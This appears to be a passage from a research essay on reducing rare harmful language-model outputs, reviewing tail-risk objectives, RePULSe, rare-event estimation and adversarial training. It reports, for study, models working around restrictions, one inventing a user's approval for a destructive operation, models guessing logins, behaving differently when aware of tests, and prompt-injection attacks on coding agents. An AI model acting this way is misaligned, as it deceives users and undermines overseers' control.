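The method ranks the responses to each prompt separately. Every update uses 8 prompts with 32 responses each, and each prompt gets an α of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. A small network predicts the threshold η from the prompt and α. Training raises η when fewer than a fraction α of the responses fall below it and lowers η when more do. Another small network turns α into a mix of adjustments to the language model's attention layers. This adds about 1% to the smallest model's parameter count.

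Liu and colleagues used Pythia-70M, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The tasks were positive reviews, RealToxicityPrompts, and Safe-RLHF, a set of prompts covering 19 categories of harm. The baselines included the untrained model, the same model with an instruction about risk in its prompt, and separate models trained with Chaudhary and colleagues' method at each α.

To test a model, they sampled 64 responses to each prompt and averaged the lowest scores. The table gives the results for Pythia-70M on Safe-RLHF, where higher scores mean less harm. The risk-conditioned model was not trained at either evaluation level, 20% or 80%.

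| Model | Worst 20% of responses | Worst 80% of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Untrained, with a risk instruction | 0.98 | 1.63 |
| Separate model, α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Separate model, α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Separate model trained at the tested α | 8.58 | 9.21 |
| Risk-conditioned model | 8.54 | 9.19 |

The single model nearly matched the separate ones. Liu and colleagues also had another language model, Gemma 4, rate the safety of the responses. On Safe-RLHF, it rated responses from the separate models trained at the tested α as safer in 52% to 56% of comparisons.

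The study provides less evidence on whether tail training beats average-reward training, because none of its models was trained on the plain average. The closest is the model with α = 0.9, which scored almost 3 points lower on the worst 20% than the model with α = 0.1. But it also scored lower on the worst 80%, even though its training objective is almost the same as that measure. This suggests that its training went badly, perhaps because Liu and colleagues kept the default hyperparameters for these baselines.

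On the review task, the results show the expected tradeoff. The α = 0.1 model scored 0.66 on the worst 20% and 0.79 on the worst 80%, and the α = 0.9 model scored 0.29 and 0.89. However, these scores are averages of probabilities, and they can't all be right. The α = 0.9 model also scored 0.69 on the worst 60%. The responses between the 60% and 80% marks would then have to average

(0.8 × 0.89 − 0.6 × 0.69) / 0.2 = 1.49

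which is impossible for a probability.

The results for the larger models have a similar problem. For the separately trained models, all 20 Safe-RLHF scores listed for Pythia-2.8B are exactly 0.05 higher than those for Pythia-70M, all 20 review scores are exactly 0.01 higher, and all 20 toxicity scores are exactly 0.005 higher. The Llama scores on Safe-RLHF are all 0.11 or 0.12 higher. The standard deviation between runs on Safe-RLHF is about 0.2, so it is hard to see how separate training runs could produce this pattern. Until someone explains or reproduces these figures, the results for the larger models don't count as independent confirmation.

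### Why a batch rarely contains the harmful output

Even if all these results hold up, they concern fairly common failures. The lowest α in the risk-conditioned study is 0.1, and its test samples 64 responses per prompt, which would include an output that occurs once in 10,000 responses only 0.6% of the time.

Training has the same problem. If a harmful output has probability p, the chance that a batch of n responses contains at least one is

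1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 1/10,000 and n = 512, the chance that a batch contains at least one harmful output is 5%. The worst 5% of such a batch is 26 responses. In 19 out of 20 batches, all 26 are ordinary weak answers, such as vague or badly written ones. In the twentieth, usually 25 are ordinary weak answers and one is harmful. The table shows how quickly the signal weakens, assuming that harmful outputs always get the lowest rewards.

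| Frequency of the harmful output | Batches of 512 that contain one | Average share of the worst 26 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.4% | 20% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 40% | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05% | 0.002% |

When a harmful output has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring, nearly all of CVaR training would go toward making mediocre answers slightly better. This could improve the CVaR score without changing how often the harmful output occurs.

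A very low reward can partly make up for rarity, because CVaR gives more weight to responses that fall further below the threshold. If a typical weak answer falls short by 1 point and a harmful one by 20, the harmful output gets about 4% of the weight over the whole run. All of that weight falls in one update out of 20, where the harmful output gets about 44%, which makes training noisy. The reward model must also recognize the output as terrible. If it gives a high score to a dangerous answer that is fluent and sounds helpful, that answer won't be in the tail.

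Lowering α doesn't help unless the batch grows too. The tail must contain at least one response, so α = 1/10,000 requires a batch of at least 10,000. If one response in 10,000 is harmful, a batch that size has only a 63% chance of containing a harmful one, and raising the chance to 95% requires about 30,000 responses. If training ranks the responses to each prompt separately, it needs about 30,000 for every prompt.

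Average-reward training has the same problem because it depends on the same samples. Neither objective can directly penalize an output that the model didn't produce during training, although training on similar outputs may make it less likely. As training reduces failures, the remaining ones appear less often in later batches.

### Sampling bad outputs on purpose

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by drawing some samples from a second model. The method, RePULSe, trains this model alongside the main one to produce low-reward responses. Each update of the main model combines an ordinary reinforcement-learning step on its own responses with a step that lowers the probability of the second model's bad responses.

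The second model aims to sample each response in proportion to

π(y|x) · e^(−κr)

where r is the reward and κ controls how strongly the sampling favors low rewards. The factor π(y|x) keeps the search on outputs that the main model might really produce, instead of the worst text imaginable. Suppose a harmful output has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and a reward 5 points below that of every other response. With κ = 2, its relative weight rises by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and it would make up 69% of the samples.

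The second model only approximates this distribution, so the method weights each sample by its target probability divided by its probability under the second model. Both models change during training. When the main model stops producing one kind of bad output, the target distribution shifts toward the remaining bad outputs.

Zhao and colleagues first tried this on a problem small enough that they could calculate the answer exactly. They trained DistilGPT2, a small language model, to complete a single prompt with at most two tokens (words or parts of words). An output counted as bad if it contained a word from a short list, mostly swear words. With standard reinforcement learning, the probability of bad outputs fell quickly at first but then nearly stopped falling. With RePULSe, it kept falling and ended much lower. Average reward was nearly the same for all the methods.

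The more realistic tests used SmolLM-135M-Instruct, with responses of up to 20 tokens, and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with responses of up to 100. The 20,000 training prompts mixed ordinary requests with adversarial ones meant to provoke harmful answers. An output counted as bad if its reward was below −5 for SmolLM or −7 for Llama. Zhao and colleagues set these cutoffs by reading outputs, so that most responses below them were egregiously bad.

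The experiments compared RePULSe with two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, a version of standard reinforcement learning that subtracts an extra penalty from low rewards, and a version of RePULSe that draws the bad samples from the main model itself. Every method used the same total number of sampled responses. Because RePULSe draws samples from two models, its main model got half as many updates.

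The experiments measured each method's average return (reward minus the penalty for moving away from π₀) and its share of bad outputs on new prompts. On Llama, RePULSe gave a better tradeoff between the two than the alternatives. On SmolLM, it did so only among models that rarely produced bad outputs. When every method got the same number of updates, its advantage was larger on both Llama and SmolLM. The comparison with the version that samples from the main model indicates that the benefit comes from finding bad outputs and not just from penalizing them.

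RePULSe also seemed to make the models harder to attack. Zhao and colleagues used an automated search for text that provokes a harmful answer when added to a prompt, and counted an attack as successful if any of 1,000 responses was bad. Fewer attacks succeeded against the RePULSe models, but the test included only ten prompts.

Standard training couldn't have removed the bad outputs completely even with unlimited samples. The response probabilities that maximize the average of G are proportional to

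π₀(y|x) · e^(r/β)

The Llama experiments used β = 2, so an output with a reward 10 points below the rest becomes about 150 (e⁵) times less likely relative to them. If the starting model produced it once in 100 responses, the best possible model would still produce it about once in 15,000. Making it rarer lowers the average return, so RePULSe is designed to achieve a larger reduction for the same loss of return.

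Zhao and colleagues tested Llama on 10,000 responses from each of five training runs. That is enough to measure a rate of 1 in 1,000, but at 1 in 10,000 they would expect only five bad outputs in total. The same reward model both trained the language models and identified the bad outputs, so neither training nor testing would catch harmful answers that it scores highly. RePULSe did well partly because more updates would have helped the models little. With a weaker penalty, where more updates still helped a lot, it fell far behind baselines that got twice as many. The second model is deliberately harmful, and Zhao and colleagues warn that a capable version could do damage if someone leaked or stole it.

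### Measuring what training leaves behind

Checking whether any of these methods works for harmful outputs as rare as 1 in 10,000 responses also takes many samples. In 500 ordinary responses, such an output has only about a 5% chance of appearing at all, so a test of that size will usually give the same result for a model that sometimes produces it as for one that never does.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from roughly 500 samples. This standard statistical method for rare events draws samples from a distribution in which the event is more common, then corrects for this by weighting each sample according to how likely the original model was to produce it. The estimates matched those from ordinary repeated sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

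They also put 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreaks, to five safety-trained models. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, they found harmful answers to between 6 and 60 times as many requests as when they checked only one answer. The automated judge may have wrongly flagged some of these answers. If it flagged just 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even for a perfectly safe model.

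Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes in a question's wording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a low estimate for one wording doesn't guarantee a low rate for others. A study of tail training would therefore need to estimate the rates for many versions of each question, before and after training.

### The comparison that is missing

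In image and text classification, training on average loss with balanced classes often did as well as tail objectives. The closest equivalent for a language model is to add prompts and examples that involve harmful outputs, then train on average reward. None of these studies compares that approach with a tail objective while tuning both equally.

Chaudhary and colleagues trained standard and risk-averse RLHF on the same prompts, but they did not test standard RLHF with extra hard prompts. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, every trained baseline uses a tail objective. Zhao and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of the objective, since they trained all their methods on a mix that included adversarial prompts and ran a coarse hyperparameter search for each. But they didn't train a model on CVaR, and their method, RePULSe, both finds more bad outputs and penalizes them directly.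 Their results suggest that finding the bad outputs matters a great deal, but don't show whether a model that already has plenty of bad outputs to train on would also benefit from a tail objective.

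## Which findings carry over to rare dangerous behavior

Engineers choosing between a tail objective and average-reward training have no direct comparison on language models, so they have to reason from the classification benchmarks. On those benchmarks, tail objectives rarely beat balanced average-loss training on rare subgroups, which suggests that they will also add little protection against rare dangerous behavior.

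That inference relies on an analogy between a dangerous behavior and a group like the blond men in CelebA. Whether it holds depends on five things: whether the training data contain the failure, whether anyone has labeled it, how much harm it does, how closely the model fits its training data, and how serious the side effects are.

### Whether the training data contain the failure

Most of the rare groups in the benchmarks make up around 1% of the training data, but a dangerous behavior can be a hundred times rarer. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, automated monitoring of the company's internal traffic caught the model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. In one case, a destructive operation required the user's explicit approval, and the model made up a quotation in which the user approved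 it.

If the behavior occurred in 0.01% of examples, a dataset the size of CelebA's training set would contain about 16 examples of it, compared with the 1,387 blond men in CelebA. At a rate of one in a million, the dataset would have an 85% chance of containing none, in which case reweighting could not help.

This supports the inference's conclusion but not its reasoning. Every method in the benchmarks had access to rare examples, so the results don't show which method would do best without them.

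Unlike the makers of CelebA, engineers who train language models can also produce more data on demand, by sampling more responses and choosing prompts that tend to provoke failures. If that raises a failure's share of the data to around 1%, the problem is much more like the benchmarks, and balancing becomes a sensible default.

### Whether anyone has named the danger

Class balancing is possible when someone has defined the danger as a class, as with a classifier that screens a model's outputs. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) built such a classifier for a deliberately simple task. One language model added a sentence to fan-fiction stories, and the classifier, a second language model with 304 million parameters, had to reject any sentence in which a character was injured. The researchers used injuries as a stand-in for catastrophes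 because non-experts can recognize injuries.

In ordinary stories, 2.4% of the continuations were injurious. Ziegler and colleagues raised the share to 10% in their initial training set by choosing passages where an injury was more likely. They then repeated the injurious examples up to five times, which would bring the share to about 36%. The repetition seemed to help in a preliminary test, but the difference was not statistically significant.

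So class balancing carries over directly to this kind of classifier. However, it raises the weight of the whole class, most of which may be easy to classify. The first classifier failed to flag a story in which one character tells another to look at his hand and adds, "It's your only one!" Implied injuries like this are a rare group within the class, and balancing raises their weight no more than that of the obvious injuries.

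Balancing can't be applied directly to a behavior that nobody has named. Before the incident with the invented quotation, few engineers would have thought to label outputs that fabricate a user's approval. A tail objective looks better suited because it requires only a score. CVaR, one such objective, beat class resampling on Waterbirds when Yang and colleagues compared methods without group labels.

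A tail objective, which concentrates on the lowest rewards, helps only if bad behavior gets a low reward. Anthropic found that some of its computer-use training tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, and in effect rewarded it for guessing one. In a follow-up test, every Claude model tried to guess login details in every run. A tail objective would have tended to ignore the successful guesses because they earned high rewards. It is therefore most useful when the reward model can give low rewards to kinds of bad behavior that nobody listed in advance.

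### Unequal harm

Worst-group accuracy counts every error in a group equally, but one instance of dangerous behavior can do more harm than thousands of ordinary mistakes.

A defender of the inference could answer that unequal harm calls for a different loss, not a tail objective. If leaking a password is 1,000 times as bad as giving a clumsy answer, engineers can multiply its loss by 1,000 and still minimize the average. This is reasonable if they know the failure in advance and can put a number on the harm.

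Still, when some errors do more harm than others, a model that does less harm on average can do more harm in its worst cases, and the benchmarks can't capture this. Suppose two models each handle 1,000 cases. Model A makes 30 errors that each do 1 unit of harm. Model B makes ten errors that each do 1 unit and one that does 15. Model B does less total harm, 25 units compared with 30, so it is better on average. Over the worst 1% of cases, the mean harm is 1 unit for Model A and 2.4 for Model B, so Model A is better by CVaR.

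Zhai and colleagues' result on error counts rules out this reversal when all errors are equally bad, so benchmarks that only count errors leave out the case where CVaR could help most.

The severity of failures can also change when their number doesn't. Ziegler and colleagues had one researcher rate the severity of ten failures from each classifier on a scale of 1 to 10, without knowing which classifier had produced them. Classifiers with more adversarial training tended to have milder failures. This is weak evidence, since it rests on one person's ratings of a few examples. The contractors who found the failures also tended to submit borderline cases, and researchers using the same tool could still find direct injuries.

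### Memorization and short training runs

Reweighting often has little lasting effect on networks that fit every training example, but fine-tuning usually stops well before a language model fits them all. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on newly generated responses, so there is no fixed set of outputs to memorize. A tail objective may therefore change a language model more than it changed image networks that were trained for a long time.

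However, shorter runs remove only one reason to expect no effect, which doesn't mean the effect will be good. They also preserve the effect of balancing weights. Noisy examples can make up the tail from the first epoch, whether or not the model later memorizes anything. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, CVaR did no better on average than ordinary training, even though they chose each stopping point using validation data.

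### False alarms and needless refusals

In the benchmarks, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. For a safety filter, lower precision means more false alarms, and for a chatbot it means more refusals of harmless requests.

Ziegler and colleagues deliberately accepted many false alarms. Their final classifier rejected any continuation that scored above 0.18%, on a scale where 100% means certain injury. They tested it on 100,033 ordinary continuations, of which 2,447 were injurious.

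| | Classifier rejected | Classifier passed |
|---|---|---|
| Injurious | 2,445 | 2 |
| Harmless (approx.) | 23,900 | 73,700 |

About nine in ten rejected continuations were harmless. Even so, people rated the filtered stories about as highly as unfiltered ones, because the system generated another continuation whenever the classifier rejected one. This works when there are many acceptable outputs. Someone who asks about a safe drug dose needs an answer to that question, so a false alarm is worse for them.

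Recent models can avoid harm with far fewer needless refusals. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with and without the standing instructions it receives in the company's chat application. The instructions raised the share of harmful requests that got a harmless response from 94.67% to 99.53%, which cut harmful responses by about 91%. Refusals of harmless requests on sensitive topics rose from 0% to 0.34%, or about one in 300.

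These figures provide a baseline for judging a tail objective, although none of them comes from training with one. If tail training makes a model refuse many more harmless requests than standing instructions do for the same reduction in harm, standing instructions are the better choice. A higher refusal rate may still be worth accepting if the remaining failures could be catastrophic.

### How many clean trials a low failure rate takes

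Whichever objective engineers choose, they have to check that it worked. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

If a single failure turns up, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
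|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million |

A model that meets the target can still fail the test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 200,000, half the limit in the third row, it has only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 trials without a failure. Comparing two training objectives takes even more trials. If one objective halves a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, engineers would need nearly 5 million trials of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

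Current behavioral tests are too small to confirm that a behavior is very rare. Anthropic ran about 4,100 audit sessions per model, in which another model tried to bring out bad behavior. Confirming a rate below 0.01%, the level in its monitoring report, would take 30,000 trials without the behavior, about seven times as many. A behavior that occurred in one session in 10,000 would have only a 34% chance of appearing in the audit. The audit uses unusually difficult scenarios, so a behavior may be more common there than in ordinary use. Anthropic acknowledges that some behaviors are too rare to characterize well with any feasible number of investigations.

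The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4, one of the five models they tested, gave a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes roughly once in a million tries. For one of 25 rewordings of the question, they estimated 19%. At these rates, Phi-4 would have a 76% chance of completing 300,000 trials of the original wording without a harmful answer, but it would give one almost at once when asked the reworded question.

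A model may also behave differently because it recognizes the test. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic reported that in 43% of audit transcripts for the later Mythos 5.2, the model's internal state linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. But cheema says Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behavior. If models behave better when they recognize a test, 300,000 clean trials could be consistent with a much higher failure rate in real use.

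Engineers can reduce the number of trials by extrapolating. The method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce the behavior, then extends the pattern to a larger number of queries. If a share F of all queries have a failure probability below some level, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds that level is

1 − Fⁿ

If one query in 10,000 exceeds a risk threshold, the chance of seeing at least one such query in 10,000 is 63%. A test set of 2,000 queries would probably contain none, so forecasters have to infer how common they are from the riskiest queries in the set.

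Angell and colleagues tested a forecast of this kind on 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful questions, using 30% of the rewordings to predict the risk on the rest. The predictions were accurate, but the test was easy. Both parts contained rewordings of largely the same questions, and the second part was only about twice the size of the first. A forecast for billions of real queries depends much more on whether past queries resemble future ones.

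### Searching for failures

Engineers can also search for failures directly and train on what they find. Ziegler and colleagues did this in three rounds:

1. Contractors wrote story passages with injuries that the classifier failed to recognize.
2. GPT-3, a large language model, paraphrased these passages, and the researchers kept the versions that the classifier still passed.
3. Contractors edited passages with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

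After each round, people labeled the new passages and the researchers trained a new classifier. They kept the training set at 166,210 passages by removing one ordinary passage for every new one. By the end, the searches had supplied 18,910 passages, or 11% of the set.

After the extra training, finding a new failure took about twice as long. The average time rose from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool, and from 20 to 44 without it. Attacks on the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so most of its remaining weaknesses seem to predate the extra training.

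Performance on ordinary stories did not visibly improve. Each of the four classifiers missed two or three of the 2,447 injuries, too few to show whether the natural failure rate changed. A contractor with the tool could still defeat the final classifier in less than half an hour. The results support searching for new failures over labeling more ordinary data, but they don't compare searching with reweighting, because the researchers didn't train a tail objective on the same examples.

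Some of the newer evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who use a second model to search automatically for bad responses. The contractors instead looked for inputs that the classifier handled badly. The two approaches can work together, with attackers supplying difficult prompts and the second model finding the rare bad responses to them. But Zhao and colleagues expect the search to be harder when the starting model is already well trained, because it produces few bad outputs for the second model to learn from.

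How much a search finds also depends heavily on the attacker. The security company Gray Swan built an automated attacker that hides malicious instructions in material that a coding agent reads. In tests that Anthropic reports, one version succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Claude Opus 5. A stronger version, trained longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93%. Both versions had trained on the 40 scenarios used in the test, and the model ran without its extra filters against such attacks. Anthropic considers the stronger attack harsher than real conditions, but the difference shows that one attacker's low success rate is weak evidence that another attacker will also have a low rate.

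The search also has to improve as the model becomes more capable. Anthropic had checked its computer-use tasks for exploitable flaws before training, but partly with older models that weren't capable enough to find some of them. It later found that weaker models could find more of these flaws when given much more computing time and better prompts.

### Where to spend expert labels

Experts with limited time can label ordinary training data, a validation set, or suspected new failures. On the subgroup benchmarks, group labels were more useful in the validation set than in the training set. This finding carries over to rare dangerous behavior only if the validation set contains the failure. If a failure occurs in 0.01% of completions, a million random completions would contain about 100 failures, so experts have to find failures before they can build a useful validation set.

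Ziegler and colleagues' labels show how much more efficient a search can be. The table gives the number of confirmed injuries that the classifier missed per 1,000 passages that people labeled.

| Source of the passages | Failures per 1,000 labeled |
|---|---|
| Ordinary continuations | 0.02 |
| Paraphrases of earlier failures | 210 |
| Contractors without the tool | 460 |
| Contractors with the tool | 620 |

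The first row uses a stricter threshold than the others, but this can't explain the difference, because even a classifier that missed every injury would fail only 24 times per 1,000 ordinary continuations.

The table leaves out the time it takes to write an attack. If each label takes ten seconds and two people label each passage, finding one failure among ordinary continuations would take about 280 hours of labeling, compared with 13 minutes for a contractor attacking the first classifier with the tool. A failure from ordinary data is more informative, though, because it is certain to be the kind of thing the system produces, while a contractor's may be so contrived that it would never come up.

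Once a search has found a few hundred failures, it makes sense to hold some out for validation. With 200 held-out failures, a measured detection rate of 80% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which is precise enough to choose between a model that catches 80% of failures and one that catches 90%. If experts instead labeled 200 random outputs and the failure rate were 0.01%, they would have a 98% chance of finding no failures.

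The held-out failures should include kinds that the training set lacks. A validation set of only known tricks could hide the problem that Jo and colleagues found when they added glasses to the blond men in CelebA's test set.

Labeling more ordinary training data helps most early on, when the danger is a named class and the classifier still makes common mistakes. Later, it may add very little. Ziegler and colleagues removed 18,910 ordinary passages to make room for the adversarial ones, and their classifiers did no worse on ordinary stories.
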